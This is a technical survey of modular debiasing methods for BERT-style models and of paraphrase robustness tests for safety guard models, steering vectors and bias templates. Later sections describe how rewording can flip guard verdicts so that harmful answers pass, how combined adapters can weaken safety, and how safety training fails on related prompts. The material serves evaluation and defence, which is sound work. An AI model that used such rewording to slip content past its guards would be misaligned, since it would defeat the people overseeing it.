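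The program works from a list of word pairs such as he/she and actor/actress. With more than two groups, the swaps must be consistent, as Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) explain in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*. A sentence about a Christian and a Muslim must not become one about two Jews. If the list covers three religions and a sentence names two of them, the sentence has five possible rewrites, and Xie and Lukasiewicz sample two of them.

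Swapping words can also produce nonsense, as when "She gave birth to her first son" becomes "He gave birth to his first daughter". A model trained on many such sentences may get worse at ordinary language. To avoid this, *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) has a larger language model write the second version so that it fits the context. It then discards the versions with the highest semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies when a model generates the text several times.

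### Training an adapter on the balanced text

ADELE, which Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš introduced in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* (2021), stores the effect of the swapped sentences in adapters. The base model is BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Each of its 12 layers gets one adapter after the feed-forward step:

$$\text{Adapter}(h, r) = U\,g(Dh) + r$$

Here $r$ is the output of the feed-forward step, and $h$ is the same output after BERT has normalised it. The matrix $D$ compresses the 768 numbers in $h$ to 48, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $U$ expands the result back to 768. The adapter then adds this expanded result to $r$.

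The team used 193 word pairs and about 105 million original and swapped sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books for training. The program hides 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts them. Training changes only $D$ and $U$, which have 884,736 parameters in total, or 0.8% as many as BERT. Deleting $D$ and $U$ restores the original model.

Lauscher and colleagues compared ADELE with unchanged BERT and with Zari, a model that other researchers had pretrained from scratch on swapped text.

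| Measure | BERT | BERT with ADELE | Zari |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender bias in sentences about professions (0 is ideal) | 1.33 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| Gender gap in similarity ratings (0 is ideal) | 0.313 | 0.121 | 0.087 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (100 is ideal) | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.4 |
| Correct "neutral" answers about gender and jobs | 1.0% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary inference questions | 84.8% | 84.1% | 85.5% |

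The first row compares how strongly the model associates male and female words with professions in template sentences. These scores can depend on the template's wording. In the second row, the model rates how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". The fourth row uses pairs such as "A woman bought a car" and "A physician bought a car". Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so the correct answer is "neutral".

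ADELE lowered accuracy on ordinary inference questions by 0.6 points and did not lower scores on similarity ratings. Zari scored slightly higher on these tasks, probably because it has about three times as many parameters. Unchanged BERT is therefore a fairer comparison for ADELE on both inference measures. ADELE clearly improved on BERT's results, but it still got 87% of the answers about gender and jobs wrong.

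ADELE can also overcorrect. On a test of associations with science and art, BERT initially showed only a statistically insignificant bias, with an effect size of 0.79. After debiasing, the effect size was −0.98, so the association had reversed. A developer therefore has to check the direction of a bias as well as its size.

The team also attached adapters to a multilingual version of BERT and trained them on English text alone. Bias on the profession test fell from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package, includes an implementation of the method.

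### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Lauscher and colleagues did not train all of BERT's weights on their own swapped sentences, so their results don't separate the effect of the data from that of the adapter. Xie and Lukasiewicz made this comparison. They trained BERT and a small GPT-2 on swapped Wikipedia text, either by changing all the weights or with one of three kinds of attachment:

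- *Prompt tuning* places 16 trained vectors before the input.
- *Prefix tuning* places trained vectors in the attention step of every layer.
- *Adapter tuning* uses the same design as ADELE, but with smaller adapters.

For gender bias, the adapters had about 304,000 parameters, the prefixes about 295,000 and the prompts about 12,000, compared with 110 million in BERT and 124 million in GPT-2.

The table shows the percentage of CrowS-Pairs items for which each model scored the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, so 50 is ideal. The last row gives results for self-debiasing, which relies on a description of the unwanted text.

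| Version | Gender: BERT | Gender: GPT-2 | Race: BERT | Race: GPT-2 | Religion: BERT | Religion: GPT-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 57.3 | 56.9 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.6 | 54.7 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 72.8 | 61.0 |
| Prompt tuning | 57.6 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 83.1 | 58.3 |
| Adapter tuning | 51.7 | 52.3 | 57.2 | 61.3 | 68.0 | 62.1 |
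| Self-debiasing | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 56.2 | 58.1 |

On CrowS-Pairs, adapters reduced gender bias more than full fine-tuning did in both BERT and GPT-2, and StereoSet gave the same ranking. Adapters also did less damage to GPT-2, whose perplexity rose from 29.7 to 35.3 with adapters and to 81.8 with full fine-tuning. The gender part of CrowS-Pairs has only 262 pairs, though, so BERT's improvement with adapters amounts to about 15 pairs.

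The results for race and religion were worse, even though the team made the attachments much larger. In three of eight comparisons, none of the three attachments reduced bias by a statistically significant amount. Prompt tuning raised BERT's score for religion by 20 points. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect the cause is the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more ambiguous words. "White", for example, may describe a person or a wall. Self-debiasing needs no such list, which may explain why it did better here. Full fine-tuning had mixed results on the same data, so the poor results probably come more from the swapped sentences than from the attachments.

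The savings in training were modest. Fully fine-tuning BERT took about 6 hours and 19 gigabytes of memory, while training the attachments took 4 to 5 hours and 12 to 17 gigabytes. The storage savings are larger for a developer who wants a separate module for each bias. A gender adapter takes up less than 0.3% of the space of another copy of the model, and the larger adapters for race and religion take up about 3% to 6.5%.

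### Debiasing once for many tasks

Developers usually train a model like BERT further for a particular task. If debiasing lasted through this training, one debiased model could serve many tasks. Lauscher and colleagues tested this by training BERT with ADELE on 10,000 to 200,000 inference questions. They updated all the weights, including the adapters'.

After training on 10,000 questions, the model was still much fairer than BERT without ADELE. After 25,000, only a small advantage remained. The team calls this *fairness forgetting*. It resembles the loss of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data. The measurements varied a lot between the five runs, so it's unclear exactly how much training causes it.

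To prevent the loss, the team froze the debiasing adapters and trained a second set on top of them for the task. The share of correct "neutral" answers about gender and jobs rose from 12.7% to 55.7%. Accuracy on ordinary inference questions fell from 84.1% to 81.3%.

This is the best result in the study, but its cause is less certain than it looks because the comparison has no version with task adapters alone. Task adapters change the model less than full training does, and this might by itself preserve some neutral answers. A developer repeating the experiment should include a version with only task adapters.

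Xie and Lukasiewicz also tested adapters on a later task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". They describe training the original models directly on such sentences, so their results show that adapters can learn this task with little gender bias, but they don't show that earlier debiasing survives this training. On the harder sentences, BERT with adapters had a smaller gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped cases than fully fine-tuned BERT (0.5 points versus 2.9), but a lower average F1 score (66.3 versus 69.5).

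### Hiding an attribute from a classifier

Another group of methods is for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier first turns a text into a vector $z$ and then picks a label from $z$. If $z$ contains no information about a person's gender, gender can't influence the choice. Three teams with overlapping members, all based at least partly in Linz in Austria, built removable modules for this purpose and tested them on the same three tasks:

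- predicting one of 28 occupations from a biography without names or pronouns, while hiding gender
- sorting tweets into hateful, abusive, spam or normal, while hiding whether the dialect is African American or White American
- predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, while hiding the author's gender and age group

Their main training method uses an *adversary*, a small network trained to predict the attribute from $z$. The module receives the adversary's training signal multiplied by a negative number, so it changes $z$ in ways that increase the adversary's error. The two train together, and if training succeeds, the adversary ends up doing little better than guessing.

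To measure what remains, the researchers freeze the model and train new probes to recover the attribute from $z$. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the probe's accuracy on each group. Guessing gives 50% for two groups and 20% for five.

Hiding an attribute from a classifier is different from making generated text less biased. A chatbot needs to keep track of gender to continue "Maria was late, so" with "she". Removing that information could damage the text, and its absence from one vector would not prove that the chatbot avoids stereotypes. Even for classifiers, hiding an attribute does not guarantee equal treatment. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* that their method does not directly ensure that every group gets equally good results.

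### Fusing one adapter per attribute

Kumar and colleagues' method, DAM, starts with a separate adapter for the task and one for each attribute. The team trains the task adapter without any debiasing and each debiasing adapter without the task. It then freezes them all and trains a fusion layer, which combines their outputs:

$$o = a_t v_t + \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i$$

Here $v_t$ is the output of the task adapter, $v_i$ is the output of the adapter for attribute $i$, and $k$ is the number of attributes. The weights $a$ are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the input. If the task adapter gives (4, 2), the gender adapter gives (0, 2) and both weights are 0.5, the result is (2, 2), which has a smaller first number than the task adapter's output and the same second number.

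Using the task adapter alone restores the version without debiasing. This is useful because the hidden attribute is relevant to some inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a search engine that should ignore gender for "how to become CEO?" but not for "earliest pregnancy symptoms".

With BERT-Base, DAM trains about 25 million parameters. This is far fewer than the 110 million trained in full fine-tuning, but it is not a tiny addition to the model.

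### Storing a few changed weights

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, store the difference between the original weights and the debiased ones:

$$\theta_{\text{gender}} = \theta + \delta_{\text{gender}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{gender}} = m \odot w$$

The numbers in $w$ are possible changes to the weights, $m$ determines which changes to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. For example, if three weights are (0.8, −0.3, 0.5), with $w$ = (0.2, 0.1, −0.4) and $m$ = (0, 0, 1), the new weights are (0.8, −0.3, 0.1). The developer needs to store only the last change and its position.

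The team trained each *difference subnetwork* to perform the task well, remove the attribute, and change as few weights as possible, with a limit of 1% of BERT-Base's parameters. Hiding age took the full 1%, while hiding gender took only 0.01% (about 11,000 parameters) in the same tweets and 0.27% in the biographies.

A developer can train the subnetworks together with the classifier or add them to a finished one. Training them together usually removed more information, but it doesn't help someone already using a classifier. Unlike an adapter, a difference subnetwork adds no computation once merged into the weights.

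### Adjusting the strength with a gate

A module that is either on or off gives the developer only two choices. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, introduced ConGater, a gate with an adjustable strength $\omega$. As with the $\lambda$ in Apple's adapters, the developer can change it without retraining. A small network computes a number $v$ for each activation $h$, and the gate then multiplies the activation by a factor between 0 and 1:

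$$h' = h\left(1 - \frac{\log_2(\omega+1)}{1+e^{v}}\right)$$

At $\omega = 0$ the factor is always 1, so the gate changes nothing. If an activation is 2.0 and $v = -3$, the gate reduces it to 0.89 at $\omega = 0.5$ and to 0.09 at $\omega = 1$. If $v = 3$ instead, the activation is still 1.91 at $\omega = 1$.

The team trains the gate only at $\omega = 1$, but intermediate values also work. In tests with BERT-Base, probes recovered less of the attribute as $\omega$ rose, and task accuracy stayed about the same.

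### Results for classifiers

The table gives each team's results with BERT-Base and an adversary. "Recovered" is the balanced accuracy of the probes, so values closer to 50% are better.

| Version | Occupation accuracy | Gender recovered | Hate speech accuracy | Dialect recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Kumar and colleagues** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning without debiasing | 85.1% | 67.2% | 84.8% | 95.9% |
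| Debiasing by full fine-tuning | 84.2% | 58.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| DAM | 84.9% | 58.9% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| **Hauzenberger and colleagues** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning without debiasing | 84.1% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Debiasing by full fine-tuning | 84.2% | 56.9% | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| Subnetwork, trained with the classifier | 84.2% | 53.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| Subnetwork, added afterwards | 84.5% | 61.6% | 81.3% | 66.0% |
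| **Masoudian and colleagues** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning without debiasing | 84.6% | 67.3% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
| Debiasing by full fine-tuning | 84.0% | 60.8% | 81.0% | 84.4% |
| ConGater at full strength | 85.0% | 58.7% | 81.0% | 67.5% |

The modules lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and removed about as much information as full fine-tuning, or more. The results are not enough to tell which module is best, because the same baseline recovered 73.0% of the dialect labels in one study and over 84% in the other two, and this gap is larger than most of the differences between modules. Hauzenberger and colleagues also warn that their dialect results varied considerably between runs.

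Dialect remained easy to recover in every version. The dialect labels came from a statistical model, not from the people who wrote the tweets, so even complete removal would hide only the model's predictions.

The probes and adversaries have nearly the same design, with two layers and the same nonlinear function. A module may therefore learn to hide an attribute specifically from this kind of network, and a stronger probe might recover more. When Hauzenberger and colleagues trained their modules without an adversary, by reducing the distance between the two groups' vectors, the same probes recovered gender from the biographies 58.8% to 64.5% of the time. With an adversary, the figures were 53.7% and 61.6%.

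Masoudian and colleagues also used ConGater in a search engine, where it reduced task performance much more. They measured search quality by the position of the first relevant result among the top ten. A search scores 1 if that result comes first and one third if it comes third. They measured neutrality by counting gendered words in the results.

| Version | Search quality | Neutrality |
|---|---:|---:|
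| Full fine-tuning, no debiasing | 0.234 | 0.904 |
| Full fine-tuning, mild debiasing | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Full fine-tuning, strong debiasing | 0.079 | 0.972 |
| Ordinary adapter, strong debiasing | 0.023 | 0.965 |
| ConGater, $\omega = 0.8$ | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, $\omega = 1$ | 0.168 | 0.970 |

At about the same neutrality, ConGater's search quality was more than twice that of full fine-tuning. Search quality was still 28% lower than without debiasing, so a developer would probably prefer a lower debiasing strength for most searches. An adjustable gate also lets someone turn debiasing down where it matters most, which Masoudian and colleagues say would be dangerous in job recommendations, for example.

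### Adding modules for gender and age

Only the tweets with gender and age labels allow a test of two attributes at once. The table shows results with BERT-Base. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for gender and 20% of the time for age.

| Version | Task accuracy | Gender recovered | Age recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Kumar and colleagues** | | | |
| No debiasing | 92.2% | 71.1% | 42.3% |
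| Full fine-tuning for both attributes | 92.4% | 52.0% | 27.4% |
| DAM with both adapters | 92.4% | 51.6% | 22.0% |
| **Hauzenberger and colleagues** | | | |
| No debiasing | 93.5% | 70.4% | 53.6% |
| Gender subnetwork | 93.7% | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| Age subnetwork | 93.7% | 63.7% | 31.7% |
| Both subnetworks, added together | 92.3% | 57.7% | 32.0% |
| One subnetwork trained for both | 93.6% | 52.6% | 30.9% |

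DAM hid both attributes well, but the developer has to train a new fusion layer for each combination of attributes, because the layer learns from the task and all the chosen attributes at once. *MAFIA* (2024) also fuses separately trained adapters, one for each kind of bias, but trains them on swapped sentences.

The subnetworks are a stricter test because the team simply added both sets of changes to the finished classifier:

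$$\theta' = \theta + \delta_{\text{gender}} + \delta_{\text{age}}$$

The combination hid each attribute about as well as the matching subnetwork did alone, which supports the claim that separately trained modules can work together. Neither subnetwork lowered accuracy alone, but the combination lowered it by 1.4 points. Training one subnetwork for both attributes hid gender better and avoided most of that loss.

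The effects of two modules may not add up, because the network contains nonlinear functions. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If its input is 3 and each module lowers that input by 2, either module alone reduces the output from 3 to 1. Together they reduce it to 0 rather than -1, because the output can't be negative.

Gender and age are also related in these tweets. The age subnetwork alone reduced the recovery of gender from 70.4% to 63.7%. When Hauzenberger and colleagues trained the age subnetwork together with the classifier, recovery fell to 53.8%, and adding the gender subnetwork reduced it by only one more point. Two modules whose effects overlap this much are an easy case for combining, so the experiment gives little idea of how five modules for unrelated biases would behave.

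### The order of the modules

Difference subnetworks can be added in any order, since $\delta_{\text{gender}} + \delta_{\text{age}} = \delta_{\text{age}} + \delta_{\text{gender}}$. Order does matter for modules applied in sequence. If one module halves an activation of 4 and the next subtracts 1, the result is 1. In the opposite order it is 1.5. Stacked adapters have a further problem, as Kumar and colleagues point out about ADELE's task adapters. The upper adapter is trained on the lower one's output, so removing or replacing the lower one gives the upper one different input from what it was trained on.

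*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) studied whether order matters when editing individual facts in a model, compressing it and making it forget information. The results depended on which change came first, and compression made editing and forgetting less effective. None of these changes is a bias module, but compression could also make a bias module less effective, so a developer who attaches one to a compressed model has to test it on that model.

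### From BERT to chat models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT, its relatives and GPT-2, which have roughly 11 to 125 million parameters. These models are far smaller than current chat models and were not trained to follow instructions. A chat model writes long answers, so a lower score on CrowS-Pairs or a less informative vector is only indirect evidence about its behaviour. For direct evidence, the developer would have to compare complete answers to prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

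Research on newer models is more informative about side effects than about how well debiasing adapters work. Li and colleagues found that steering vectors for flattery and other behaviours changed how often chat models refused harmful requests, so a bias module could do the same. Ding (2026) found in *Colluding LoRA* that adapters that are harmless on their own can make a chat model less safe when loaded together.

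Campbell and colleagues' router reduces this risk by activating only one module for each draft, but a draft with two kinds of harm then gets only one kind of correction. A developer who wants to combine modules has to test the combinations as well as each module alone. Ten modules form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, even before varying their strength or order, so it is more practical to allow a few fixed combinations and test each for bias, refusals and ordinary performance.

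## Testing a component on reworded content

A paraphrase test checks whether a component gives the same verdict when the developer rewords an input without changing its meaning. An ordinary test set contains one phrasing of each item, so a guard that reacts to particular phrases can score well on it and then fail when users word the same content differently. HaloGuard's training pairs are unlike paraphrases because they share most of their words but differ in purpose.

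### The test procedure

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a test for guard models that developers can adapt to other components:

1. Collect texts of the kind the component will judge.
2. Produce several paraphrases of each text, usually with a language model.
3. Discard the paraphrases whose meaning has changed.
4. Score the original and all remaining paraphrases.
5. Group the originals by their own score, and count how many in each group have at least one paraphrase with a different label.

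If original $i$ has the label $\ell_{i0}$ and its paraphrases have the labels $\ell_{i1}, \ell_{i2}, \dots$, the *flip rate* of a group of $N$ originals is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\ell_{ij} \neq \ell_{i0} \text{ for at least one } j\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. Nobody has to decide which texts are really harmful, so the test is cheap. For the same reason, it measures only consistency. A guard that labels everything as safe has a flip rate of zero.

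The third step is the hardest. If a paraphrase adds or removes a threat, the label should change, so a change in the guard's verdict shouldn't count as a flip. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, uses a fairly thorough check. One model reworded 285 questions, and two other models independently judged each pair. They had to confirm that the meaning and the task's constraints were preserved, the English was natural, and the wording had really changed. The researchers also read 50 of the paraphrases and found no change of meaning.

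Pinneri and Louizos used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the paraphrases and to check them. They tested it as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% as very similar. When the researchers accepted only pairs to which the judge assigned at least 98% certainty, this share rose to 92%, but they then accepted only 6.5% of the very similar pairs. They describe such a certainty threshold as optional, so some of the flips they counted may be correct responses to a changed meaning. One of their examples turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorized people in.

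A developer should also test a change that leaves the words the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, used a *placebo* that only added a space at the end and removed double spaces. They subtracted the verdict flips it caused from those caused by real rewording, because some guards change their verdict even when the wording hasn't changed.

### Flip rates of six guards

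Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. These guard models score a chatbot's answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and label it safe if it scores at least 0.5. In one example, a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41. It therefore labelled the second refusal unsafe, perhaps because it contains the word "unsafe".

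In the main test, Qwen answered prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. The table groups the flip rates by the score of the original answer.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between) | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% |
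| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, since a change from 0.52 to 0.48 is enough to cause one. Flips in the first column are more worrying because, if the original label was right, each one means a harmful answer could get past the guard when reworded.

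These rates look high partly because one flip among many paraphrases is enough. If each of $n$ independent paraphrases has a probability $q$ of changing the label, the expected flip rate is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each of 15 independent paraphrases had a hypothetical 3% chance of flipping the component's decision, 37% of originals would have at least one flip. Conversely, if 50% of originals had at least one flip, the probability per paraphrase would be only 4.5%. Real paraphrases of the same text are not independent, so the true probability could be higher. The share of originals with at least one flip is a good measure of the risk from someone who keeps rewording a text until it passes. For people who phrase something once, the share of individual paraphrases that flip is more informative.

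The 50% for Llama Guard 3 8B also seems to rest on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos do not report the group sizes, but they also give a flip rate of 59.09% for all originals that this guard scored below 0.5. The smallest counts that produce this percentage are 13 out of 22. If those are the actual counts, the confidently unsafe group had at most 22 answers, and the uncertainty around 50% runs from about 30% to 70%. The confidently safe group must have been much larger, because a rate of 0.25% requires about 400 answers. The difference between the two groups is therefore real, but the first column is too imprecise to rank the guards.

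The researchers also used two sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases that people had written and checked, one for refusals and one for agreeing with the user. Averages over many prompts hid rare but extreme failures. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.96, close to the 1.00 of a standard refusal. But after at least one prompt, the paraphrase scored 0.98 lower than the standard refusal.

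Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much smaller effects in newer models. They tested 19 guards that check whether an agent's next action is safe, using six English rewordings of the user's request: one paraphrase by a person, four styles from a language model and one version with typing errors. For each general model used as a guard, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. For four guards built specifically for agents, the average difference ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points.

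This doesn't show that newer guards have overcome the problem. The researchers reworded only the request and left the action that the guard had to judge unchanged. They also counted each verdict separately, which gives lower numbers than counting the originals for which at least one verdict flipped. The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when they removed the request altogether, so there was no reason for rewording it to change them.

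### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also used paraphrases to make the guards more stable. In their *consistency training*, all versions of an answer get the same target score $\hat p$, and the training reduces the average distance between the guard's scores $p_i$ and this target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - \hat p\right|$$

The target comes from the guard's own scores, so the method needs no human labels. Using the mean or median as the target lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a dataset of answers with human safety labels. The mean made the guards more consistent largely by raising their scores, so they labelled more answers as safe.

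The researchers' alternative depends on how the scores are distributed. It first converts each score to $z_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. It then measures skewness from the three quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ of these values:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the skewness is positive and the target is a low percentile, such as the 25th. If a few score much lower, the target is a high percentile, such as the 75th. If the distribution is roughly symmetric, the target is around the 40th percentile.

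Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. The mean is 0.50, which would barely count as safe. The skewness is 0.80, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25, and training pulls the two high scores down towards the other three.

This works well if most of the scores are right. If the guard correctly gives one paraphrase of a harmful answer a low score but wrongly gives the other four high scores, the target is high and the guard learns to give the first paraphrase a high score too. A developer therefore still needs to test the guard against human labels after training.

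The training takes little compute, using LoRA with a rank of 1 or 2 for four epochs on one graphics processor. The flip rate, averaged over the three confidence groups and six guards, fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.6 percentage points, a relative increase of about 2.5%. ShieldGemma was still right on fewer than half of the items.

The average flip rate is a poor summary, though, because it gives each confidence group the same weight and the groups change during training. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides every $z_i$ by the same number. With a temperature of 5, a score of 0.05 becomes 0.36, which moves the answer from the confidently unsafe group to the ambiguous one. Temperature scaling alone lowered the average flip rate from 36.1% to 21.1% without changing any labels.

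Splitting the originals at the threshold of 0.5 avoids this problem. The table gives flip rates before and after consistency training. The last column covers paraphrases in four styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk.

| Guard | Originals labelled unsafe | Originals labelled safe | Confidently safe originals, new styles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
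| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.09% → 50.00% | 0.54% → 1.59% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.49% → 36.78% | 1.29% → 2.90% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.66% → 65.35% | 1.48% → 2.33% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.44% → 46.84% | 4.28% → 3.63% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.38% → 35.71% | 1.09% → 1.78% | 9.69% → 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.64% → 33.80% | 0.84% → 3.56% | 11.52% → 10.18% |

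All six guards became more consistent on answers they had labelled unsafe, but five became less consistent on answers they had labelled safe. With the new styles, label flips among answers confidently labelled safe rose in three guards and fell in three. The low targets may be responsible, since they pull some scores down towards the threshold. If so, the training prevents some missed harm but causes more false alarms.

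Even these groups differ slightly before and after training, because it changes the labels of some originals. A fairer test would group the originals by their scores before training and keep those groups for both measurements. It would also count flips from unsafe to safe separately from flips from safe to unsafe, because the two cause different errors.

The new styles are an unusually hard test, and few users write in styles such as pirate speech. But before any consistency training, the flip rate for the smaller Granite Guardian's confidently safe answers was 0.77% with ordinary paraphrases and 49.44% with the new styles. A developer who tests only one kind of paraphrase could badly underestimate how much wording affects a model's answers.

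### Steering vectors that reverse their effect

A steering vector does not classify text, so the test is whether it pushes the model in the same direction for every prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the answer without the desired behaviour from the logit of the answer with it. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the *steerability*.

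Suppose that as the vector's strength goes from −1 to 1, the difference rises from −1 to 1 for one question and falls from 0.5 to −0.5 for another. The slopes are 1 and −0.5, so their average is 0.25. A developer who looks only at the average would conclude that the vector works, although it makes the behaviour less likely for the second question.

In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. This was partly due to the answer format. Tan and colleagues took the usual precaution of making A the desired answer as often as B when they built the vectors, but some vectors still worked better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B.

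The team then added instructions to the prompts to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually kept working, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but on average they worked less well, particularly in Qwen. They also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because developers steer a model to change what it normally does. An instruction to behave differently is a bigger change than a paraphrase, so these figures don't show how much rewording alone would matter.

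In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis made public in 2026, Braun (2025) looked for ways to predict which steering vectors are unreliable. Across 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B, steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Two properties of the training activations predicted the result. The first is how closely the individual differences point in the same direction as their average, which is the vector. In the earlier example, the differences (2, −1) and (1, 2) gave the vector (1.5, 0.5), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. Differences of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) would give (0.5, 0.5), with a similarity of 0.32, because they largely cancel. The second property is how clearly the activations with and without the behaviour separate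 along the vector. When the two groups overlap, a shift that is right for some prompts is wrong for others.

A developer can calculate both measures from a few hundred training pairs before steering the model. The evidence is a correlation between datasets in a single model from 2023, so poor agreement suggests that a vector may fail but doesn't prove it.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The directions of the resulting vectors varied widely, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type was clearly more reliable than the others. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the rest. The agreement was much weaker for individual questions, and it was negative for some pairs of prompt types. Changing the training prompts may therefore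 change which users get the reversed effect without making it any rarer.

### Bias scores and the wording of templates

Wording can also affect the tests developers use to judge a component. Many bias tests insert names or group terms into a few fixed sentences, as in the profession test for ADELE. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded such templates by hand, had a small group of experts check the new versions, and then repeated four kinds of bias test with RoBERTa.

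One sentiment test compares the scores for men and women in the template "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]". A reworded version is "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". The conclusion changed for 13 of the 40 reworded templates. A significant difference between men and women disappeared in nine, a new one appeared in three, and the difference reversed direction in the remaining template.

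The changes were larger in a test where the model fills in a missing word. The researchers counted the negative traits that the model associated more strongly with men than with women.

| Template | Negative traits associated more with men |
|---|---:|
| "[Target] is [trait]." | 21.10% |
| "[Target] was [trait]." | 70.96% |
| "[Target] can be described as [trait]." | 2.74% |

A developer could report that the same model is biased against women or against men, depending on the verb. The past tense changes the meaning a little, and Seshadri and colleagues did not require exact equivalence, but it is hard to see why the change in tense should reverse a stereotype.

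Their headline figures, which range from a reduction of 81% to an increase of 162%, need some care. The 81% refers to a difference between the genders that went from only −0.037 to 0.007. A percentage of such a small number is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changed. A more informative measure from the same test went from −0.114 to 0.175 when the researchers put the template in the passive voice, which reverses the direction of the bias.

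*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), written at about the same time, reached consistent results with more models and greater changes to the sentences. Both studies concern small classifiers and fill-in models, so the effect may differ in size in current chat models. Either way, a developer who wants to know whether a debiasing module works should write many versions of each template, measure each with and without the module, and report the spread as well as the average. If the module lowers the bias in one version and raises it in another, a score from a single template could support either conclusion.

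### Models with safety training

Safety training within a model can have the same weakness as separate components such as guards and steering vectors. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* that models trained to refuse a harmful question can still answer closely related questions in ordinary wording. The trained refusals therefore depended partly on the request's wording.

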